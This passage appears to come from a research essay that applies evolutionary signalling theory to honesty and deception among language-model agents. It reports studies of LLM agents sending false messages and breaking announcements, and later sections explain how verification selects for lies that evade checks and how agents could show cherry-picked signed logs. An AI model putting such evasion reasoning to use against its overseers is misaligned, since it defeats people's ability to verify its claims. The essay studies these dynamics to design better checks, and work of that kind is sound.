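| 0.3 | 33% | 30% | 60 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 33% | 60% | 120 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 33% | 90% | 180 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Below the honesty threshold, raising the cost of lying makes receivers more trusting but does not make lying rarer in the long run. Suppose $c_L$ rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Lying now has a negative average payoff, so liars become less common at first. Claims are then more reliable, so receivers that accept them get higher payoffs and spread. This continues until receivers accept 60% of claims and lying breaks even again. By then, the share of incapable senders that lie has returned to a third.

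Doubling the cost of lying has doubled the number of lies that succeed, and so the amount of functional deception. It has also doubled the number of capable senders that are hired. Receivers gain nothing from the change, because at the hybrid equilibrium their losses from hiring liars exactly cancel their gains from hiring capable senders. They benefit only once $c_L$ exceeds $V$.

Short of that threshold, only changing the receivers' payoffs can make lying rarer. If a receiver lost 4 instead of 2 from a bad hire, only a sixth of incapable senders would lie, and receivers would accept the same share of claims as before.

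The equilibrium also depends on $c_H$ being lower than $c_L$. If the two were equal, capable senders would also gain nothing by making the claim when $\beta = c_L/V$. Selection would then not favour true claims over false ones, and mutation would gradually erase any difference between the two types' behaviour. Plain text takes about the same effort to write whether it is true or false, so it cannot sustain even partial honesty unless something else raises $c_L$ or makes lies less rewarding.

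*The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* (Wagner, 2013) found the same pattern in a version of Spence's job market. Less able workers produce 1 and education costs them $e$, while more able workers produce 2 and it costs them $e/2$. When $e$ is below 1, there is a hybrid equilibrium in which employers treat education as proof of ability with probability $e$. For any such $e$, the share of less able workers who get educated equals the share of more able workers in the population.

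### Why lying and trust may cycle

A population may circle the hybrid equilibrium instead of settling there. Applying the replicator equation separately to senders and receivers gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = 0.6\,(\beta - c_L), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} = 0.4 - 1.2\,\alpha.$$

The left side of each equation is the growth rate of the odds of lying or trusting, and the right side is the payoff advantage of lying or trusting. The 0.6 appears because a rule about lying matters only when the sender is incapable.

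Suppose $c_L = 0.3$ and that, at the start, few incapable senders lie and receivers accept 80% of claims. Liars gain more than they lose, so lying spreads. The acceptance rate also rises until a third of incapable senders lie, and then it starts to fall. Lying keeps spreading until receivers accept fewer than 30% of claims, after which liars lose more than they gain and lying declines. Once fewer than a third of incapable senders lie, the acceptance rate rises again and the cycle repeats.

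Under these equations the cycle is a closed loop. The odds return to their starting values after each loop, so the equations' right sides must average zero over it. This means $\beta$ averages exactly $c_L$ and $\alpha$ averages exactly one third. These are the equilibrium values, so they describe the population's long-run average even if it is never at equilibrium.

If a payoff advantage of 1 multiplies a strategy's odds by about 2.7 per generation, small cycles at $c_L = 0.3$ last about 34 generations. An experiment that stopped after 25 generations could show lying increasing or decreasing, depending on where in the cycle it began.

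Mutation shrinks the loops because it adds most to whichever strategy has become rare, which pulls the population back from the extremes. If 1% of copies switch strategy in each direction every generation, the hiring game at $c_L = 0.3$ spirals in to a resting point where about 35% of incapable senders lie and receivers accept about 28% of claims.

Mutation may be biased in AI populations. Suppose the model that rewrites prompts removes the instruction to lie from 5% of the copies that carry it. This bias acts like an extra penalty for lying, so receivers respond by trusting more. Acceptance rises from 30% to about 43%, while lying stays at one third. Lying would fall only if the bias exceeded about 28%.

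### The Sir Philip Sidney game

Most of the research on hybrid equilibria uses the Philip Sidney game, which John Maynard Smith published in 1991 to illustrate the handicap principle. The game is named after a wounded officer who, according to the story, gave his last water to another wounded soldier. In the usual biological version, a chick may beg and its parent decides whether to feed it.

*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) gives the payoffs for a chick that can beg its parent for food. A fed chick has fitness 1. An unfed chick has fitness $1-a$ if it is needy and $1-b$ if it is healthy, where $a$ is greater than $b$. Begging lowers a chick's fitness by $c$, whether it is needy or healthy, and feeding it lowers the parent's by $d$. Because parent and chick are related, each one's payoff also includes the other's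 fitness multiplied by their relatedness $r$.

Suppose food adds $a = 0.8$ to a needy chick's fitness and $b = 0.4$ to a healthy chick's, providing it reduces the parent's fitness by $d = 0.3$, and the relatedness between parent and chick is $r = 0.5$. Feeding a needy chick then changes the parent's inclusive fitness by $ra - d = 0.1$, and feeding a healthy one changes it by $rb - d = -0.1$. Being fed raises the chick's inclusive fitness by $a - rd = 0.65$ if it is needy and $b - rd = 0.25$ if it is healthy. The parent and chick therefore disagree about feeding only when the chick is healthy.

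Begging costs every chick the same, but needy chicks benefit more from it. If the cost is between 0.25 and 0.65, only needy chicks find begging worthwhile, and honest begging is stable. If the cost is below 0.25, healthy chicks beg too whenever parents respond reliably.

Suppose 30% of chicks are needy, so that a parent with no information does best to feed none. In a hybrid equilibrium with $c = 0.1$, all needy chicks and 43% of healthy ones beg, and parents respond 40% of the time. At $c = 0.2$, 43% of healthy chicks still beg, but parents respond 80% of the time.

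In both cases, begging costs less than the 0.25 that full honesty requires. In *Between cheap and costly signals*, Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013) therefore propose that partial honesty could explain how animals with conflicting interests communicate without significant signal costs. According to Kane and Zollman, the three also showed that hybrid equilibria arise in several other signalling games with a partial conflict of interest. Such equilibria could help explain why biologists often measure lower signal costs than the handicap principle predicts.

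### Why silence can also be stable

As in the hiring game with a positive $c_H$, a silent population can persist even when honest signalling would also be stable. The first needy chick to beg loses $c$ and gains nothing, because no parent responds to begging yet.

Silence can even be better than honest begging for both parents and chicks. Suppose 80% of chicks are needy, with the other values unchanged. A parent with no information now does best to feed every chick. If the population switched to honest begging at $c = 0.25$, needy chicks would lose 0.25 by begging for food they used to get without begging, and healthy chicks would lose food worth 0.25 to them. Parents would gain a little by not feeding healthy chicks but lose more because begging harms their needy offspring, for an average net loss of 0.08.

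Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann pointed out this problem in 1997. Bergstrom told Quanta Magazine in 2013 that finding an evolutionarily stable strategy does not show that evolution can reach it. Artificial agents may stay silent for the same reason. *Maynard Smith revisited* reports that reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, mostly learned to give the resource without waiting for a signal when the payoffs favoured this. Fewer did so as the payoffs approached the point where giving freely stopped being best.

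### Which equilibrium a population reaches

A basin of attraction is the set of starting populations that lead to a particular outcome. An equilibrium can be stable and still have a tiny basin, so that few populations reach it.

Suppose that in the hiring game $c_L = 1.2$, so that full honesty is stable, and that at the start half of each type claim and receivers accept half of all claims. Too many claims are false at first, so acceptance falls to roughly a third. If $c_H = 0.9$, capable senders need receivers to accept 90% of claims to break even, so they stop claiming before acceptance recovers, and eventually nobody claims. If $c_H = 0.1$, they need only 10%, so true claims keep spreading while false ones disappear, and the population becomes fully honest. The honest equilibrium is stable in both cases, but from this start selection reaches it only when $c_H = 0.1$.

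In *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, Huttegger and Zollman describe their 2010 study of basins of attraction in the Sir Philip Sidney game. Where parent and chick had a partial conflict of interest, honest begging was less likely to evolve than silence. In some cases it evolved from fewer than 20% of random starting populations, although it was the game's only evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). They also found that at lower signal costs, populations near the hybrid equilibrium stay near it without converging to it, which is a weaker form of stability.

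Even shared interests do not guarantee honesty. Huttegger and Zollman cite simulations of a game with three equally likely states, three signals and three acts, in which sender and receiver always want the same response. About 5% of starting populations ended with only partial communication.

Kane and Zollman extended the 2010 analysis to many more payoffs. They drew 1,000 random versions of the Sir Philip Sidney game in which honest begging was stable, and ran each from 1,000 random starting populations for 10,000 generations. In almost half of the games, hardly any of the starting populations evolved honesty. Honesty evolved more often when the signal reduced the signaller's fitness less. They then drew 1,000 games in which the signal reduced fitness too little to sustain full honesty, and ran them for 50,000 generations because evolution near the hybrid equilibrium is slow. Populations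 reached partial honesty much more often than they had reached full honesty in the first set.

Signals reduced fitness by different amounts in these two sets of games, so Kane and Zollman also gave chicks a choice between a more harmful signal that could support full honesty and a less harmful one that could support only partial honesty. In the vast majority of 1,000 games, more populations evolved to use the less harmful signal at the hybrid equilibrium than evolved full honesty. Full honesty was the more common outcome only when the more harmful signal reduced fitness slightly and the other reduced it almost not at all. As a signal's effect on fitness approaches zero, receivers at the hybrid equilibrium accept hardly any claims, and the population becomes hard to distinguish from a silent one.

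Wagner's job-market model gave a similar result under conditions that favoured honesty. He set the cost of the more expensive level of education at 1.025, just above the minimum of 1 that honesty required, and varied the cost of a cheaper level. At every cost he tried, more populations ended up at or around the hybrid equilibrium than at the honest one.

These simulations compare partial honesty only with handicaps, so they don't show that it beats every kind of full honesty. In the Sir Philip Sidney game, signalling burdens honest and dishonest chicks equally, so any signal burdensome enough to deter liars is just as burdensome for honest senders. Kane and Zollman note that other mechanisms could still explain honest signals. If the penalty for lying exceeds $V$ but honest claims carry almost no penalty, the hiring game has no hybrid equilibrium, and full honesty should be much easier to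 reach. Partial honesty is the likeliest informative outcome when lying carries some penalty but not enough to deter every liar, or when full honesty places a heavy burden on honest senders.

The frequencies also depend on the researchers' choice to draw the games' payoffs uniformly at random, within the required limits. Nobody knows how often such payoffs occur in nature or in markets for AI agents.

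### Populations with chance

The simulations by Kane and Zollman and by Wagner assumed infinite populations without mutation. In *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025) simulated individual senders and receivers, so chance could affect who reproduced. According to the study's data and code, they started populations either fully honest or silent, ran them for 1,000,000 generations, and classified the outcome by average behaviour over the last 200,000.

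The code includes an example with 1,000 senders and 1,000 receivers, each playing ten games per generation. A third of the senders are the right type, meaning that receivers benefit from accepting them. Signalling lowers the right type's payoff by 0.1 and the wrong type's by 0.5, while acceptance raises either type's payoff by 1. Receivers gain equally from accepting the right type and refusing the wrong type. In the hybrid equilibrium for these values, half of the wrong type lie and receivers accept half of all signals.

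Chisausky and colleagues found that populations evolve towards hybrid equilibria across a range of costs, but then swing irregularly and often widely around them. The rate and size of mutations affected how large the swings were. When either signallers or receivers evolved faster, the other side's swings could become smaller, presumably because, for example, fast receivers react before lying has changed much. Populations that started without signals had difficulty evolving them.

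A single measurement of such a population can be misleading. If 10% of incapable agents are lying, an observer might call the population mostly honest, although the share of liars may be rising towards 60%. An average can also mislead, and Kane and Zollman report a warning that partial honesty may look like full honesty with some random error. They suggest checking whether senders differ in how they signal and receivers in how readily they respond, since both should vary in a hybrid equilibrium.

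There is also some evidence from humans. In *Communication without common interest*, Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2020) had people play a game where signals cost too little to align the two sides' interests, and found that partial communication could still occur.

### Are mixed equilibria too fragile to matter?

At a hybrid equilibrium, a liar that becomes honest does exactly as well as before, and so does a receiver that becomes more trusting. Selection does not directly act against small departures, so the equilibrium is not an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), and a real population seems unlikely to stay near it.

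Some mixed equilibria are fragile. In the Hawk–Dove game, two players each choose to be aggressive or peaceful, and each does best to choose the opposite of the other. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* describes a laboratory experiment in which people matched within one group settled close to the mixed equilibrium. When the same people played as two separate groups, they moved away from it towards an asymmetric outcome. Small differences between the groups grow because when one group becomes slightly more aggressive, the other does better by being peaceful, which makes aggression more rewarding for the first group.

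The hiring game also has two separate roles, but there a departure from equilibrium provokes a response that opposes it. More lying reduces trust, which makes lying unprofitable. No individual has to randomise or calculate the right frequency of lying, because a population can contain some agents that always lie and others that never do.

This opposition produces cycles but doesn't make them shrink. Wagner points out that a slight change in the copying process can turn closed loops into spirals towards or away from the equilibrium. Copying in whole generations produces spirals away from it, because each side responds to how the other behaved one generation earlier. In the hiring game at $c_L = 0.3$, with selection as strong as in the earlier example, this widens small cycles by about 1.7% per generation. The 1% mutation rate considered earlier more than cancels this widening. Wagner also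 proved that populations converge to the hybrid equilibrium if agents gradually switch to the currently best strategy instead of copying successful agents.

The objection is stronger in small populations. Among twenty agents, a wide swing can easily eliminate the last liar or the last trusting receiver. If liars disappear, trust spreads until mutation produces a new liar, who does very well. If trusting receivers disappear, capable senders gain nothing by claiming, and any positive $c_H$ can drive the population into silence before trust returns. Small populations should therefore alternate between honesty and periods of lying, or fall silent, more often than the equations suggest.

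### The prediction

When $c_H < c_L < V$ and both sides evolve, raising $c_L$ from 0.3 to 0.6 should double the share of claims that receivers accept and leave the average frequency of lying at about a third. Doubling the receiver's loss $L$ should halve the frequency of lying without changing the share of claims accepted. Experimenters should compare averages over several complete cycles, in populations large enough that both strategies survive.

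The result should differ if receivers cannot evolve. With acceptance fixed at 50%, all incapable senders should come to lie at $c_L = 0.3$ and none at $c_L = 0.6$. An experimenter who used fixed receivers would therefore wrongly conclude that a moderate cost of lying is enough to stop it. Where honest claims have a positive cost, populations that begin silent should often stay silent, even at costs where populations that begin with some trust become partly or fully honest.

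## Verification, punishment and reputation

When agents communicate in plain text, most of the disadvantage of lying has to come after the claim. Receivers may check claims, punish senders that lied or stop dealing with them. These responses can make lying less beneficial without disadvantaging honest senders. But receivers evolve too, and they do not always benefit from checking or punishing.

### Checks at a fixed rate

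Suppose that the operator of the hiring market checks a share $q$ of the claims that receivers accept. If a claim is false, the operator cancels the job and fines the sender $F$. A believed liar then earns on average

$$(1-q)\,V - qF, \quad\text{which falls to zero at}\quad q = \frac{V}{V+F}.$$

If $V = 1$, the operator must check every accepted claim when there is no fine, half when the fine is 1, and a fifth when the fine is 4.

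The operator may also fine honest senders by mistake. If this happens to a share $e$ of capable senders, claiming benefits them only while $e$ is below the same threshold, so full honesty requires

$$e < \frac{V}{V+F} < q.$$

A heavier fine lets the operator check less often but leaves less room for mistakes. At $F = 4$, capable senders stop claiming once the operator wrongly fines a fifth of them.

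Below the threshold, the market collapses as it does when claims are free, rather than settling into partial honesty. At the hybrid equilibrium, liars incur $c_L$ even when receivers reject their claims, so distrust eventually makes lying unprofitable. Under these checks, a liar is fined only if believed, so the expected fine shrinks along with trust. If the operator checks 40% of accepted claims and the fine is 1, a believed liar still earns 0.2 on average, so lying spreads for as long as receivers accept any claims.

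### Checks that receivers pay for

An operator can commit to a rate of checking, but receivers that use their own resources to check do better to stop checking once lies are rare, which gives liars a new opportunity. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

Let a check cost the receiver $k$ and always reveal a false claim. The receiver then refuses the liar, who also pays $F$. If $\varphi$ is the share of claims that are false, a trusting receiver earns $(1-\varphi)G - \varphi L$ per claim and a checking receiver earns $(1-\varphi)G - k$. The two do equally well when

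$$\varphi = \frac{k}{L}.$$

With $k = 0.2$ and $L = 2$, the share of claims that are false settles at 10%. Lying still breaks even at $q = V/(V+F)$, but $q$ is now the share of claims that receivers choose to check.

| Cost of a check $k$ | Fine $F$ | Claims that are false | Claims checked | Successful lies per 1,000 senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 22 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 10% | 20% | 36 |
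| 0.1 | 1 | 5% | 50% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 5% | 20% | 17 |

Halving the cost of a check halves the share of signals that are false. Quadrupling the fine for lying leaves that share unchanged, but receivers check less, so more lies succeed.

The heavier fine reduces lying only at first, as a higher $c_L$ does at the hybrid equilibrium. While receivers still check half of all claims, liars facing a fine of 4 lose 1.5 on average. As lies become rarer, receivers that don't check become more common until lying breaks even again.

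This result holds only if receivers set the rate of checking by their own payoffs. If an operator fixed the rate at 30% and receivers believed unchecked claims, raising the fine from 1 to 4 would lower a liar's average payoff from +0.4 to −0.5 and eliminate lying. A check must also reduce the receiver's payoff by less than $GL/(G+L)$, or 0.67 in the hiring game. Above that threshold, when lies are common enough that checking is better than accepting every claim, refusing every claim is better still.

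Finally, the fine must not go to the receiver that catches the liar. If it does, the false share settles at $k/(L+F)$, because catching a liar earns the receiver $F$ as well as avoiding the loss $L$. Raising the fine from 1 to 4 then reduces checking and also cuts the false share from 6.7% to 3.3%.

### Why cheap words can stay honest

Peacocks and sparrows both signal to receivers whose interests differ from theirs, but the peacock's train takes far more effort to produce than the sparrow's black bib. In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) attribute this difference to whether receivers can verify the signal. A bib indicates fighting ability, which another sparrow can test by coming closer or starting a fight. A peahen cannot test a male's genes until her offspring grow up, when it is too late to punish him. Lachmann and colleagues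 therefore predict that signals will take little effort to produce where interests coincide or receivers can verify the claim, and a lot of effort elsewhere.

In this respect, human language resembles the sparrow's bib. If a dealer sells a car that gets 20 miles per gallon and says it gets 30, the buyer may sue him or ruin his reputation. The buyer is unlikely to retaliate if the dealer says it gets 10, although this claim is just as false. Honest speakers face no such punishment, but it rises sharply as soon as a speaker exaggerates in a way that harms the listener.

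Language also needs this kind of enforcement because people build sentences from reusable words. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a language with three words for food and three for numbers, which a hungry person uses to ask a relative for help. If honesty depended on the effort of producing each word, saying "two" would have to take enough effort to stop someone who needs one goat from asking for two. Asking for two apples would then take too much effort to be worthwhile. Listeners who punish lies can instead base the penalty on the whole sentence.

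If receivers punish small exaggerations heavily, an honest speaker who is misunderstood can be punished heavily too. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect selection to favour precise signals wherever receivers impose the punishment.

Lachmann and colleagues also argue that such penalties should last. Senders can evolve ways to produce a signal with less effort, but they cannot reduce a punishment that others control, and receivers are unlikely to benefit from reducing it. The inspection game is a counterexample, since a receiver that skips the check saves $k$. Lachmann and colleagues acknowledge that a full account would have to explain why enforcement is evolutionarily stable.

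### Wasps with painted faces

Queens of the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* fight over rank when starting nests. Those with more broken black markings on their faces tend to be better fighters, yet producing the markings places no obvious burden on the wasp. In *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp*, Tibbetts and Dale (2004) altered the markings to test whether rivals punish false signals. Subordinate wasps with altered faces received considerably more aggression than wasps whose paint left the pattern unchanged. Milius reports in *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots* that fights with the altered wasps also lasted unusually long.

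Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, tested whether rivals attack wasps that look strong or react to a mismatch between looks and behaviour. They changed looks and behaviour separately, painting some wasps to look like the top quarter of the population and treating some with a hormone substitute that makes wasps behave more dominantly. Each wasp spent two hours with an untreated stranger of similar weight. There were 81 trials, about 20 for each combination of the two treatments.

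| | Ordinary behaviour | More dominant behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original markings | Little aggression, stable ranks | Little aggression, but ranks often unsettled |
| Markings of a strong wasp | More aggression, ranks more often reversed | Little aggression, stable ranks |

Only wasps that looked strong but behaved ordinarily received more aggression than controls ($p = 0.015$). Wasps that both looked and behaved strong did not, so a strong face alone does not provoke attacks.

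Tibbetts and Izzo explain that a wasp may win a higher rank if it keeps fighting a rival that looks strong but behaves weakly than if it trusts the rival's face. The punishment is therefore a by-product of the attacker's self-interest. They also note that wasps trust faces in short contests over things of little value, but test them in longer contests or when more is at stake. The inspection game predicts this, because a check is worthwhile only when $\varphi L$ exceeds $k$, and $L$ is larger when the prize is more valuable.

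These results may not hold for the whole species. *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* (Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues, 2011) reports that many queens in Spain and Italy have plain yellow faces. Larger wasps had markings that were more broken up in New York and Italy, but not in Hungary or in Michigan, where Tibbetts and Izzo caught their wasps. Markings there could still indicate fighting ability, but not simply by indicating size.

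Similar evidence comes from the Princess of Burundi cichlid, a fish that darkens a stripe on its face when it is ready to fight and lightens it when it loses. Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues (2017), in *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, altered the stripes and showed each fish its own reflection. They concluded that the fish punish false signals. But the fish may have been reacting to unfamiliar faces instead, since the altered stripes were darker or paler than any natural ones in the experiment.

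### Who pays for the punishment

The inspection game assumes that someone imposes the fine. A receiver that has caught a liar has already avoided the loss $L$ and gains nothing more by punishing it. If punishing takes time or resources, receivers that only refuse liars do better than those that also punish them, and the fine disappears. Lying then remains profitable until receivers check nearly every claim.

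This problem does not arise when punishers gain from punishing, as the wasps do. In *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, Clark and Kimbrough (2017) simulated 3,000 agents in three castes that differed in strength. Agents signalled their caste, truthfully or not, and could fight or flee. The winner of a fight took 25%, 50% or 75% of an honest loser's resources, depending on the winner's caste, and 25 percentage points more from a liar. When an agent ran low on resources, a new one replaced it and copied the signalling rule of the richer of two random members of its caste.

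At the start, 85% of agents lied, but after two million encounters lying had almost disappeared. When Clark and Kimbrough halved the model's main parameters, the middle caste still became honest, but about a third of the top caste went on lying. When they cut the parameters to a tenth of their original values, lying in the top caste did not decline at all.

Clark and Kimbrough conclude that deception can persist under moderate punishment, but their simulations don't clearly show this. When they reduced the punishment, they also reduced the agents' initial resources, the cost of fleeing and the winnings from honest losers. In the mildest setting, an average of only one top-caste agent died per run, so there was almost no selection. In the intermediate setting, lying in the top caste was still declining and might have disappeared in a longer run.

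### Reputation when lies come to light

A receiver can also punish a liar by not hiring it again, which requires no fine and protects the receiver from further losses. Suppose that each agent can do 40% of the jobs it meets. An honest agent then earns an average of 0.4 per round. A lie brings in 1 immediately, but if it comes to light, nobody hires the agent again. With probability $q$ of discovery and $n$ expected further rounds, honesty is the better option when

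$$0.4\,qn > 1.$$

For reputation to deter lying, the agent must expect more than 2.5 further rounds if every lie comes to light, or more than five if only half do. An agent that cannot do any of the jobs earns nothing by being honest, so reputation does not deter it, although exclusion may limit it to one successful lie.

Reputation deters an agent less when it is close to retirement. If receivers know which round is the last, those that refuse all claims in that round do better. Senders then have no future trust to lose by deceiving in the round before it. Over many generations, selection can remove trust from each earlier round in turn. An uncertain end prevents this, because any round may be followed by another.

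Reputation also fails if excluded agents can return under a new name, because a liar who is caught then loses no more than the price of a new identity. If every lie is discovered but the liar keeps its pay, a new identity must cost at least 1 in the hiring game to deter lying. A market could charge an entry fee of that size, which honest agents would pay once and liars would pay again after each discovery. Over 20 jobs, the fee would reduce an honest agent's income by 0.05 per job.

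### Reputation when nobody detects a lie

Receivers often never learn whether a claim was true. *Honesty through repeated interactions* (Rich and Zollman, 2015) shows that repeated dealings can keep signals honest even then. In its version of the Sir Philip Sidney game, a parent never finds out whether a begging chick was hungry. The parent knows only how often the chick begs, and it stops responding to a chick that exceeds some limit.

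In the earlier example, chicks are needy 30% of the time, and food adds 0.65 to a needy chick's inclusive fitness and 0.25 to a healthy one's. If the parent's limit on begging is also 30%, the chick does best to beg only when it is needy. Begging once while healthy means giving up one meal when needy, for a net loss of 0.40, and exceeding the limit means getting no food at all. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium even if begging itself has no cost. The parent never has to carry out its threat, so an observer would see honest begging without any cost. To reveal the cost, Rich and Zollman suggest making a chick appear to beg too often.

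This mechanism needs repeated meetings and parents that recognise their chicks. It also has exceptions, such as cuckoo chicks, which get more food from reed warblers by begging faster than the warblers' own chicks do. Experiments on alarm calls give the mechanism some support, since several rodent and primate species adjust their responses to how often an individual calls, though not all species tested do.

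The mechanism also depends on food being worth more to a needy chick. In the hiring game, a job is worth 1 to a sender whether or not it can do the work, so an agent with a limited number of claims has no reason to save them for jobs it can do. It would have a reason if pay depended slightly on results. If a job it cannot do were worth 0.9, an agent without a limit would still claim every job, but an agent limited to claiming 40% of jobs would do best to claim those it can do. The limit would not make an agent honest if it couldn't do any of the jobs, because it could still falsely claim 40% of them.

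### Selection for lies that pass the check

In practice, some lies are harder to detect than others, and checking selects for the harder ones. The cases discussed so far leave this out because every lie in them has the same chance of discovery.

Suppose the operator checks every claim and the fine is 1. The check catches 90% of crude lies but only 10% of polished ones. A crude lie then earns an average of −0.8 and a polished one +0.8, so crude lies disappear and polished ones spread. If all 600 incapable senders in a population of 1,000 tell crude lies, the check catches 540 of them. If they all tell polished lies, it catches 60. The operator would record 89% fewer lies, even though the number of successful lies had risen from 60 to 540.

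Selection favours any kind of lie that the check catches less often than $V/(V+F)$. A fine above 9 would deter even the polished lies, but it would also drive out honest claims unless the operator wrongly fined fewer than one honest sender in ten.

The wasps may have a similar blind spot. Rivals were no more aggressive towards wasps with both a false face and hormone-induced dominant behaviour than towards controls. One could argue that the hormone had made the painted face accurate, since it improves a wasp's chances of winning, and treated queens dominated their rivals in 70% of trials in an earlier experiment. Either way, rivals test how a wasp behaves during a contest, so a wasp that behaves as its face suggests will pass, whatever causes the behaviour.

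### Signals that nobody can fake

An index is a signal that cannot be faked because of a physical or technical constraint. A standard example is the roar of the red deer. Larger stags have longer vocal tracts, which give their roars lower resonant frequencies, called formants. In *Red deer stags use formants as assessment cues during intra-sexual agonistic interactions*, Reby, McComb and colleagues played stags artificial roars with altered formants. The stags were more attentive and roared back more often when the formants simulated a larger caller.

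Stags exaggerate their size by pulling the larynx down towards the breastbone as they roar. This lengthens the vocal tract and makes them sound larger than other animals of their size. But the larynx can't go past the breastbone, and larger stags have longer necks, so once all stags exaggerate as much as they can, the roar again indicates which of them is larger.

Számadó and colleagues object that a constraint of this kind explains how a signal stays honest now, but not why selection hasn't removed the constraint. They also point out that it is hard to tell whether an animal cannot fake a signal or could fake it but would lose by doing so. For example, a stag with an unusually long neck might sound larger, but the neck could harm it in other ways.

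Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry reach a compatible conclusion in *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty* (2014). They added a mechanism of signal growth to a costly-signalling model and found that, because dishonesty is costly, selection can favour indices as one mechanism that produces honesty.

A software agent's statement that it can do a job is not an index, because nothing physical ties the statement to the agent's ability. A reproducible test run is closer to an index. The receiver gives the agent a new task, runs the test on a machine that the agent does not control, and can repeat the run to confirm the result. An incapable agent cannot pass by describing itself better, but it may pass if it has seen the task before or if a more capable agent takes the test in its place.

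A signed log is a weaker index. A digital signature shows who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record was true or complete. If the agent signs its own log, the log is only a claim by the agent. If the platform that ran the jobs signs it, the agent cannot invent successes but may be able to leave out failures. An agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts could run 100 jobs and show a customer only the roughly five successes. The log must therefore include every attempt, under an identity that the agent cannot discard.

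The objection about stags also applies here, although the constraint on software depends on somebody maintaining it rather than on anatomy. Selection among agents will favour any variant that finds a gap in that constraint. Even an imperfect index can help by making claims easier to check. If a test run reduced $k$ from 0.2 to 0.01 and still caught every lie, the share of claims that are false would fall from 10% to 0.5%.

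### The prediction

If an operator checks a fixed fraction $q$ of accepted claims, lying should spread when $q$ is below $V/(V+F)$ and disappear when it is above, where $V$ is the sender's gain from an undetected lie and $F$ is the fine for a detected one. With $V = 1$, this threshold is 0.5 for a fine of 1 and 0.2 for a fine of 4. If receivers instead do the checking, their checking rate evolves, and each check reduces their payoff by $k$, then halving $k$ from 0.2 to 0.1 should halve the long-run share of claims that are false, from 10% to 5%. Raising the fine from 1 to 4 should reduce the share of claims that receivers check from 50% to 20%, without a lasting effect on lying, unless the fine goes to the receiver that caught the liar.

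Where honesty depends on reputation, lying should increase when an agent gains more from a lie than it loses by taking a new identity. If receivers can recognise the last round, they should stop trusting senders in that round first and then in earlier ones. If some lies are harder to detect, selection should replace the lies that a check catches with lies that it misses. An experimenter must therefore know, independently of the check, which claims are true, because the number of lies caught may fall while deception rises.

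## Whether language-model agents meet the theory's assumptions

Biologists built this theory for animals. Its predictions carry over to language-model agents if five premises hold:

1. Agents differ in how they signal, and their copies inherit the difference.
2. Agents with higher payoffs leave more copies.
3. New variants arise without regard to whether they will pay.
4. Receivers can change as well as senders.
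5. Agents' behaviour follows payoffs rather than habits from training.

An operator who copies profitable agents can make the first two assumptions true. Language models often violate the third, experimenters often violate the fourth, and the fifth is only partly true.

### What copies inherit

Pilgrim and colleagues' agents inherited system prompts, which affected how often they got their sums right. But a prompt only makes some behaviour more likely. In Taylor and Bergen's (2025) *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, eight language models each played the same short game 144 times, and Llama 3 70B sent a false message in 71 of its trials. Copies do not inherit such chance variation, so selection can act only on the difference that a change of prompt makes to the overall rate of a behaviour.

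Taylor and Bergen found that the same instruction reduced false messages more in some models than in others. When they added the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong", false messages fell from 23 to 0 for GPT-4 Turbo and from 41 to 15 for Claude Sonnet, but only from 71 to 58 for Llama 3 70B.

Selection is slower when variants differ less in payoff. In the hiring game with free claims and trusting receivers, an incapable sender that always lies earns 1 more than one that never lies. Two prompts that make such a sender lie 50% and 40% of the time differ in payoff by only 0.1, so selection takes ten times as long to replace the second with the first.

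"Payoff" here means whatever affects how many copies an agent leaves. If a firm copies its most profitable agents but deletes any that it catches lying, the risk of deletion lowers the payoff from lying. Points in a game are not payoffs in this sense if nobody copies the winners, even if the prompt tells agents to maximise their points.

### Aimed variation

A language model that has read the results can aim its rewrites at a higher payoff, which random mutation cannot do. An agent that reflects on its own results can do the same without being copied.

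*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly such changes can happen. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose what to do. It then saw everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs, and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

One game was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split the bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive dish. Groups of Claude Opus 4.6 agents broke all their announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. If a payoff advantage of 1 multiplies a strategy's odds by about 2.7 per generation, as in earlier examples, selection would need about seven generations to reduce lying from 99% to 6%. But reflection does not always reduce lying. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke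 at least 90% of their announcements in each of the ten rounds.

The first liar also appears sooner when variation is aimed rather than random. If 1% of copies mutate into liars, a population of twenty honest agents takes about five generations on average to produce one, whereas a model that rewrites prompts might introduce lying in the first generation.

The state the population settles into should change less. An agent that revises its strategy to do better will stop when no revision helps. When no agent can do better by revising, the population is at an equilibrium. For example, Wagner proved that populations reach the hybrid equilibrium when agents gradually switch to the currently best strategy.

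Relatedness is an exception. In the hiring game, selection across the whole population removes free lies between clones, because the victim loses more than the liar gains. But an agent that reflects only on its own earnings may keep lying because it gains 1. Reflection can therefore make a team of clones less honest, the opposite of selection's effect. The relatedness prediction holds only if variation is unaimed or agents revise their strategies to raise the whole team's earnings.

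### Receivers that never change

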